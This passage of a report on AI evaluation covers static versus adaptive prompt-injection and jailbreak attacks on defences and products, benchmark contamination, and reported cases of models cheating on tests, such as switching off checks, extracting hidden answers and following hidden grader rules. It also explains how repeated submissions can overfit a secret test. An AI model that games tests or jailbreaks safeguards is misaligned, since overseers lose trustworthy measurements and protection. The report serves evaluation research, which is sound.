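Spotlighting did little to produce the measured 1% rate. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against this kind of attack, is itself one of the 12 defences, and it had already cut the static rate to 5%. Adding Spotlighting stopped the attack on about three more tasks out of 80. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the static attack.

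The same pairing of model and defence scored 1% on one test and 99% on the other because the tests measure different things. In the static test, the attacker uses one standard text, written without the defence in mind, and the task counts as a success for the defence if that text fails. In the adaptive test, the attacker can try repeatedly, and the task counts as a failure for the defence if any attempt works. In tasks where the attacker succeeded, it usually took few attempts, with a median of 37 against MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting and 14 against Gemini.

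Repetition alone would raise the figure substantially. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 60. An adaptive attacker does better by learning from each failure.

The contest shows the same effect with people. When Grok 4 had Spotlighting, 2.7% of the contestants' submissions worked. At that rate, anyone able to send a hundred such messages could expect two or three to get through, even though a company could honestly publish the number and call it low.

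The results for GPT-5 Mini are harder to interpret. The static attack had a 0% success rate with or without Spotlighting, so that test could not show whether the defence helped. Spotlighting seems to have cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, but Nasr and colleagues still conclude that defences of this type add no robustness. They note that the search's results varied a lot from run to run, and they ran it only once per task, so the improvement might be partly due to chance.

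A low static score has some value because many attackers only copy what worked on another system, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But it is a mistake to present a static score as evidence about an attacker who adapts.

### The same gap in image classifiers and a hospital

Researchers had seen the same problem earlier with image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The defences were supposed to protect classifiers from tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. Seven worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attacks use to find such changes, so those attacks failed even though the classifiers were still vulnerable. The researchers then adapted their attacks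 to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the two remaining defences trained the classifier on new attacks computed against it as it learned, and this defence resisted the outside testers' attacks well. So a strong outside test can also support a developer's claim. Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini, complain that people working on language models have forgotten the lesson, and that tests of defences are now worse than a decade ago.

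The best-known case from medicine involved no attacker. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital, where it scored 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

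The Michigan team's method was simple. They used records from different patients and their own definition of sepsis, which may explain part of the gap. Epic could have run a similar check with any hospital willing to share its data. The outsiders' advantage was that they worked at a hospital that was using the model and could see what had happened to the patients.

### Universal jailbreaks in deployed products

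The comparison is looser for chatbots in public use, because companies rarely claim a particular attack success rate for the whole product. They say that its safeguards are good enough for release, and outsiders then try to get past those safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested AI systems for longer than almost any other outside tester, usually with the company's cooperation. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its experts could use these jailbreaks to reliably get forbidden answers about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

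Jailbreaks had become harder to find in at least one area. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. The first jailbreak used a publicly known weakness that the developer may well have known about, so it is weak evidence about what developers miss. Breaking the second system took a new jailbreak, which is a much better candidate for a failure that the developer had not found.

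The 40-fold rise compares two systems, and the institute does not present it as typical. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some equally recent systems. The institute attributes this to how much work each company had put into its defences, since more capable models were barely any harder to break. Protection also varied within a single product. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes a case where it took five hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. A developer that reported only its biological tests could make such a system look robust, while an outsider who asked about something else could break it within minutes, without either making an error.

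The institute continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. In February it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

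GPT-5.6, which followed in July, may be the strongest example, because OpenAI had itself searched so hard for failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time, or about 80 years on a single chip. Human experts inside and outside the company also looked for gaps. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to the launch, according to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent.

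Some of those took only hours, but the institute's testers had extensive "grey-box" access, which means they could see or control more than an ordinary user. Other competent outsiders found nothing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, below an estimated cost of $14,000. So the institute's record shows that a well-equipped outside team can find serious failures after a developer's most intensive search, but not that outside teams in general will.

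### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies then commented on what they had learned, which provides some evidence about which findings were new to them.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results from the exercise. A version of Claude, acting as an automated tester, held thousands of simulated conversations with models from both companies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including planning attacks and making drugs. In most cases the simulated user only had to ask, though the tester had often given the model background instructions that encouraged it to cooperate. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. Every model except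 o3 showed some sycophancy, and in the worst cases models eventually encouraged users who appeared to be delusional.

OpenAI (2025), which tested Anthropic's models in the same exchange, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether they made up facts.

These weaknesses were real, but the developers had apparently missed few of them. OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen its reasoning models' strong results internally. It welcomed tests in areas it had not concentrated on, such as whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said, without giving specifics, that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its models.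 A company has an obvious reason to say that it already knew about a problem, so these remarks probably understate what each learned, but they still suggest that the exchange mostly confirmed what the developers already knew.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of each other's models also produced some errors. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using their tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic ran them in a set-up built for Claude. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's automatic grader misjudged enough answers that correcting them brought the Claude models level with o3. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its red team had developed against OpenAI's own models. These attacks did not adapt to Claude's replies, and OpenAI warns that they may have missed other weaknesses in Claude.

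### Is the comparison fair to developers?

Much of the evidence above is about defences in research papers, and a company might reasonably object that its products are better protected. A product can combine a trained model, several filters and staff who watch for abuse, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one defence at a time.

The objection is right about the size of the gap. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and an open-source tool from the Italian institute AI4I. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Disguising the requests in fixed ways hardly ever worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts, and the strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on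 about 11% of requests, according to the study's abstract. That is far below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues usually achieved. But the pattern is the same, since a tester who had used only the fixed disguises would have reported that the models were almost completely safe.

Outside testers also find failures in products. Model Armor was a product when Nasr and colleagues broke it. The UK institute works on products, and its success rate for finding at least one universal jailbreak was 100% up to the end of 2025. Better protection makes failures rarer and harder to find, which is valuable, and it makes a strong outside tester more necessary.

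The second complaint is that the public is more likely to hear about failures found by outsiders. In-house teams find failures all the time, and developers fix most of them quietly before release. When an outsider finds one, it may become a paper or a news story. Counting published discoveries will therefore make outsiders look better at finding failures than they are. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, but it would be odd for a company to publish every flaw it had fixed.

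Outside testers have no chance to find faults that the company has already found and fixed. This is a good reason not to conclude that outsiders are better testers than developers. It matters less for whether they find faults that developers missed, because the company didn't miss the faults it fixed.

A company may stay silent about a failure it knows of and release the system anyway, because it considers the risk acceptable or expects to catch abuse by other means. An outsider who then finds the failure gives the public new information but hasn't found something the developer missed. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its in-house jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests cover the model without its other protections. An outsider who had got past GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals would probably have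 found a weakness the company already knew about.

Outsiders' failed attacks go unreported too. A paper reporting that a month of attacks on a defence failed is less likely to appear than one reporting successful attacks, such as *The Attacker Moves Second*. To find out how often outsiders discover something new, a developer would have to list every fault it knows of in a system, seal the list, and open it after the outsiders had finished, which none of these studies did.

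### Effort or independence?

Most of these results show that adaptive attacks find failures that static attacks miss, not that developers cannot see the faults in their own work. Nasr and colleagues, who were outside testers throughout, measured a 1% attack success rate against Spotlighting with static attacks and 99% with adaptive ones, so the difference came from the attack and not from who ran the test.

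Google DeepMind has since shown that a developer can get the same effect on its own models. People in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan had found many prompt injections that worked on leading models, but by the autumn of 2026, attacks from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then attacked the models with groups of AI agents that shared notes on what worked. The agents succeeded against the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, in 34 of 100 scenarios.

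In this case, the developer's own staff found the failures, while the outsiders' attacks gave reassuring results because they had become static. Three of the Google researchers, Jamie Hayes, Juliette Pluto and Shuang Song, had also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. They found failures both as insiders testing Gemini and as outsiders testing most of the defences in that paper.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios within the first 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, resistance fell to 87% over the same number of attempts and to 66% over the full 320. If Google had used only the weaker attackers, it could have reported a perfect score.

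The 34% figure has its own limits because the researchers had switched off the protections outside the model, and the injected instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model may be more likely to carry out than harmful ones. In a smaller trial on an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, they left all the protections on and used a weaker attacker with only 25 attempts per task. That attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 tasks.

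Adaptive tests vary in strength, so developers who run them can still miss failures that outsiders find. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences, looks for injected instructions by checking whether a model can still repeat a secret key. Its creators tested it against some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none of them. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. Perhaps the outsiders were more skilled or had more computing power. They may also have been more motivated, since a researcher who has just built a defence has little to gain from spending another month trying to break it.

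That last possibility is probably where independence matters. Nasr and colleagues tell the creators of defences to try breaking them by hand, because nobody is better placed to know the weak points. On that view, developers know more than outsiders but often lack a reason to use that knowledge against their own systems. A company that rewarded its red team for finding failures in its product might do as well as an outside body. The evidence doesn't rule this out, because no study has given insiders and outsiders the same system, budget and access and compared what they found.

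The sepsis model is a partial exception, because the Michigan team got its result by testing the model on patients the vendor had not used, not through adaptive effort. An evaluation authority could do the same with a fixed test for accidental failures and changes of setting, provided its data came from the right places. For attacks, however, a fixed test would have given Spotlighting the same 1% attack success rate no matter who ran it.

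## What a benchmark score can and cannot show about robustness

The 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting correctly describes the result of one fixed attack on one model, and is misleading only if read as a measure of the defence in general. Any benchmark score is similarly limited, because it is only the share of a particular set of items on which a system gave acceptable outputs in a particular set-up. Inferring robustness from a high score also requires assuming that the system would do as well every time the test was repeated, that it had not seen the items before, that the items represent whatever the benchmark is named after, and that the system scored well by doing the task. Recent tests have found exceptions to each of these assumptions, some of them large.

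### Right on average

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models are consistently right on questions that people find easy. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Another asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Google's exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, so each family is a small robustness test.

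The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 solved more than 98% of the families at least once but only 18.6% every time.

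A high average score can be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a system answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it gets ten answers in a row right is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so someone who relied on it for ten answers a day would get at least one wrong answer on roughly one day in four. Over 100 answers, the chance of no mistakes is less than 5%.

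Real errors are not independent, as the exam's results show. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 right answers out of 16 in about 70% of the families. It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a few families. This is to be expected, since whatever makes a neon sign hard for a model to read will probably still be there on the second try, and in a similar sign. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception.

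Because errors cluster, the average error rate may match few users' experience. Someone who never shows the model a picture might see almost no errors, while someone who uses it mainly to read signs would see far more than the average suggests. Clustering also affects whether asking again reduces errors. Suppose two systems each score 97%. If one errs at random on 3% of its answers, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.3%. If the other always fails on the same 3% of questions, asking again doesn't help, and an attacker who finds one of those questions can exploit it every time.

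The exam probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. At least one of five models had to fail each original question in four tries, and reviewers also had to find the failure shocking. This favours questions that models answer inconsistently, so it probably also widens the gap between the two ways of counting. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models. With a random sample of easy questions, the models' two scores would likely be higher and closer together, but a reader still couldn't tell how close from the single-try average alone.

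### When the model has seen the questions

A robust system must handle inputs it has not seen before, so a test of robustness shows little if the system saw the test items in training. *CoEval* (2026) measured this effect by deliberately training a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 science questions from SciQ, a public benchmark. It then compared this model with GPT-4o mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, on those questions and on 100 new ones that tested the same ability.

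| | Public questions | Fresh questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, before memorising | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model, after memorising | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model easily beats GPT-4o mini on the public questions but loses to it on the fresh ones. The fresh questions were somewhat harder, since the small model scored about 10 points lower on them even before it had memorised anything. Afterwards the gap was 26 points, so the researchers attribute about 16 points to memorisation. The training also seems to have taught the model some science, because its score on the fresh questions rose by 21 points.

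That comparison depended on having a copy of the model from before the leak, which outsiders hardly ever have, so they have to look for traces of a leak instead. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for them in base models, which have been through only the first and longest stage of training. After answering a test question, a base model will often write more questions in the same format. The paper tested four public base models for this on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, along with the official solutions and a typing error, "examble".

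The researchers then recalculated each model's average, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | Usual average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. It may also miss some leaks, because the researchers counted an item as leaked only when the model reproduced the whole question and answer, and a model can learn from a paraphrase. Two of the four models kept nearly all their marks, so a good score doesn't have to come from leaks. Leaks may also often raise scores only modestly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a popular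 test of general knowledge, and found signs of contamination in 13.8% of them. It estimated that this added about three to five percentage points to scores, depending on the subject.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without using any of its items, for example by training on similar ones. This is harder to detect because it leaves no copied text. The makers of DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, wrote the tasks from scratch to limit contamination, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Another team, Lo and Lo, altered the requirements or starting code in 89 of the tasks, sometimes with changes as small as asking for file names in lower case, and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of this comparison in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro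 scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

These drops suggest brittleness, but some of the altered tasks may simply be harder. *CoEval* could rule that out by testing its small model before the leak. This comparison has no equivalent check, so it is unknown how much tuning, difficulty and ordinary brittleness each contributed to the drops.

A more troubling finding about Kimi-K3.1-Pro comes from Schaeffer and Räuker, whose work *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats. They tested the model on Terminal-Bench, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated scoring rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if they were in its instructions. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model kept following the old rule. Apparently it was so closely tuned to the test that it ignored the edited instructions. So tuning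 to a benchmark can cause brittleness as well as hide it.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues, who reviewed benchmarks, point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark develop techniques that suit that particular test, which has much the same effect as a leak. The usual remedy is to keep questions private, as Google has done with 432 of its exam's 544.

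### When the test measures something else

A benchmark can have fresh items and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long worried about this with tests of personality and intelligence, and they use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

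About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning that other researchers define the same thing differently or that no clear definition exists. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences.

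"Robustness" is one of the words that Bean and colleagues worry about. A benchmark with that name might contain only blurred photographs, misspelled questions, or a fixed list of attacks. Even a benchmark with a narrower name can leave out the cases where a system is brittle. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle with larger numbers, so a model could do very well on AIME and then fail on the same kind of problem when the numbers are larger.

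They are less critical of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of school mathematics, although contamination has probably inflated the scores over time. They object when readers treat a good score as proof of logical reasoning in general, a broader claim for which it is poor evidence.

The automatic checks that decide whether an answer counts can also be too weak. Many benchmarks for AI tools that repair security flaws check only whether the input that used to crash the program still crashes it. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers tested AI agents on 112 real flaws and also ran the tests that each program's maintainers had written for their own repair. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but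 passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, a typical bad patch rejected any input that looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to accept. The researchers call a patch that leaves the flaw in place worse than no patch, because the program's owner thinks the problem is gone.

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most important tests of whether AI can fix faults in real software, had the same weakness. METR asked four maintainers of the software to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what wrote each one. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had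 gone into the software. After METR adjusted for that, the acceptance rate for AI-written changes was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average. Some of the rejections were about style, but a good number were for code that didn't work.

Weak checks also distort comparisons. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced tougher tests for about half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the first-place agent dropped to fifth. OpenAI, which had released the benchmark in August 2024, stopped using it in February 2026. An internal audit had found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined, according to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

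### Passing without doing the task

Clever Hans scored well by using a route that his testers had unknowingly left open. Modern AI agents have many more such routes, because they can run programs and often search the internet. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests leading models, had searched its old test logs for cheating. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it.

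They divide it into two kinds. In what they call solution contamination, the model finds an existing answer, for instance in a newer version of the code where the fault has already been fixed. In grader gaming, the model exploits the scoring, for instance by switching off the checks that its code was failing. The highest rate they found was on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit a known weakness in a server. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the model succeeded by overloading the server until it crashed, without exploiting the weakness. The rates in the two public benchmarks they list were between 0.1% and 0.3%.

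Those rates are small, but they are lower bounds, and other evaluators have found larger effects. According to NIST, Scale AI, a company that also runs evaluations, caught models looking up the answers to benchmark questions online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. *ImpossibleBench* built versions of common benchmarks that models can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If that pattern holds, high scores will become harder to interpret as models improve.

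A model can cheat under CAISI's definition without breaking a stated rule. An agent in the Northwestern study searched a program's history, found an earlier repair of a related fault and copied it almost line for line. A human programmer might well do the same, and the researchers considered it reasonable. Copying still spoils the measurement, because the score is supposed to predict how the agent will do on flaws that nobody has repaired yet. It also makes comparisons unfair, since a model that sticks to the intended task scores lower than one that takes the shortcut.

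In June 2026, cheating left METR without a usable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, here the length of task that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates from the same set of attempts:

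| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that is true. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different wording might have changed the estimates. Discounting the cheats had a smaller effect in the earlier case of GPT-5.4, where it halved the estimate.

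METR was measuring ability, but a robustness score has the same problem. A model that passes ten variations of a task by finding the answer key each time will look perfectly robust, but it will fail on the first real task without one. The only way to catch this is to read the logs. CAISI recommends doing so, but few published scores seem to have been checked this way.

### What benchmarks are still good for

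Researchers still use benchmarks for good reasons, including low cost. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, has short, definite answers that a computer can mark, so anyone with access to a model can run it cheaply. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* also announces a private set of questions for checking whether models have overfitted to the public ones. It cautions in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but would not by itself show that a model can do research. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed come with similar precautions.

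Benchmarks also give repeatable totals. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a test based on exams for software project managers, ran each model through the full set of questions five times. The totals for any one model and style of prompt differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. Kelly and colleagues measured a different kind of stability. A model could get the same total every time while making its mistakes on different questions, because random errors largely cancel out over a long test. Repeatable totals are therefore good enough for comparing two models, or two versions of one, on the same items, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

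Publishing a benchmark's items lets outsiders check the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could identify copied questions because the originals were public. Public problems also allowed maintainers to review code from SWE-bench Verified and researchers to write tougher tests for it. A secret benchmark with equally bad tests might have kept producing wrong rankings for much longer.

Scores from several benchmarks can also make up for a failure in one. When its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research tasks. Each of those scores probably has faults, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. As *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, scores are useful, but how much they reveal depends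 on the benchmark's age, how widely its items have spread, how hard they are and who maintains it.

Bad scores are often more informative than good ones. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, anyone can see the mistake by looking at the picture, and leaked questions or cheating would not explain it. If anything, a model that fails despite having seen the questions is worse than it looks. The main danger is that the test is at fault. In the Northwestern study, just telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on one group of flaws by 20 points, and the benchmark marked one correct repair as a failure because the agent's test file clashed with the maintainers'. So an evaluator should check a sample of failures before reporting a low score as brittleness. This is usually much easier than proving a high score is deserved.

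### The claim a score supports

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the results of any audits, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on the items left after cleaning. This would at least let readers tell what the score refers to, which even a careful reader otherwise has to guess.

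An honest claim would state the version of the system, the conditions of the test, where the questions came from, and what counted as success. For the best result on Google's exam, it might read: "In results published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 97.8% of 544 easy questions without web search or code. Most of the questions were unpublished, and all were built from questions that some earlier model had got wrong. In 92.4% of the families of four similar questions, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all 16 attempts."

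## Whether keeping test data secret preserves its power to find faults

Google kept most of the questions in its exam unpublished so that developers could not train on them. An evaluation authority withholds every question, but it still has to report scores. A developer that submits many times can use those scores to fit a system to questions it has never seen.

### How scores give a test away

Suppose an authority has 1,000 secret yes/no questions. A developer with no idea how to answer them writes 100 programs. Each program answers any question as if by tossing a coin, though it always repeats its answer if it meets the same question again. The developer can then build a program that seems to do well:

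1. The developer submits all 100 programs. On average, a program gets 500 questions right. The standard deviation, a measure of how far luck moves the result, is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16 questions.
2. The developer inverts every program that scored below half, so that it answers "yes" where it used to answer "no" and the other way round. A program that got 490 right now gets 510. The average distance from 500 is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 12.6 questions, so the programs now average 512.6 right, or about 51.3%.
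3. The developer combines the 100 programs into one that answers by majority vote. On a typical secret question, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct. That number varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 votes, so its average is a quarter of a standard deviation above a tie.
4. On a normal curve, a quantity whose average is a quarter of a standard deviation above a line ends up above the line about 60% of the time. The combined program therefore scores about 60% on the secret test.

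It would score 50% on new questions, because the 100 programs answer those at random too, and inverting random answers or taking their majority vote doesn't make them more accurate.

With k submissions and n questions, the score is too high by about √(k/n) divided by π, as long as k is much smaller than n. In the example, √(100/1,000) is about 0.32, and dividing by π gives 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The developer needs four times as many submissions to double the error, and the authority needs four times as many questions to halve it. These are the expected scores on 1,000 questions:

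| Submissions | Luckiest single program | Majority vote | True accuracy of either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Simply reporting the luckiest program does limited harm, even after 1,000 attempts. Using earlier scores to design the final submission does much more.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this trick that discards the programs scoring below half instead of inverting them. It is slightly less efficient, but its error also grows with √(k/n). Rounding the scores to whole percentages would not stop it, because the trick still works when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

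Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from overfitting to a test if they can repeatedly submit systems and see the scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that attacks using this feedback don't need access to the questions. An honest team can do much the same by accident if it keeps whichever changes raise its score.

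Testing another system may take almost no computing, as McGregor and colleagues argue, but every score an authority reports slightly reduces the test's power to find faults.

### Reporting less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a developer a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the developer sees the previous best again. If the best so far is 62% and the margin is one point, a developer whose submission scores 62.4% still sees 62%. Random guessing then achieves little, because each lucky success makes the next one less likely.

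The Ladder's error provably grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, so it hardly rises as submissions increase. The trick was simulated on 4,000 items using the Ladder and the usual scores from Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to build the most accurate model. Kaggle's scores quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as luck alone would produce. The Ladder also worked well on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, where it barely changed the ranking.

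An authority could not adopt this rule unchanged, because it hides when a system has got worse. If a system scored 62% and its new version scored 40%, the developer would still see 62%. That hardly matters in a contest, but a buyer needs to know that the new version is worse. The authority could also report large drops, but Blum and Hardt's proof would not cover the modified rule. The rule also protects a test less if one company can submit under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

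*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different solution. The developer measures something on its own data, and the keeper of the secret data then measures the same thing on the secret data. If the two figures roughly agree, the keeper just confirms the developer's figure. If they don't, the keeper reports the secret figure with a small random error added. That error makes it hard to learn anything about a single item but hardly affects the overall result.

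An experiment tested this on data in which 10,000 features had no connection with the right answer, so no program could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst used 10,000 secret items to check which features looked useful, combined 500 of those features, and tested the combination on the same items. It scored more than 63%. With the new method, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy.

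The alternative is to use new items for every query, but then the test must grow in proportion to the number of queries. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* shows that if random error is added to every answer, the test only has to grow with roughly the square root of that number. A hundred times as many queries would then need about ten times as many items.

Reporting only a pass or a fail seems safer still, but how safe it is depends on the pass mark. The developer with 100 random programs needed to know only whether each one scored above or below half, so a pass mark of 50% would have given that developer all the information they needed. A pass mark of 80% would have been useless to them, since every program would have failed. But a company whose system already scores about 80% could use that mark much as the developer could have used 50%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*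 (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that yes/no answers reveal little so long as most of them come out as expected.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

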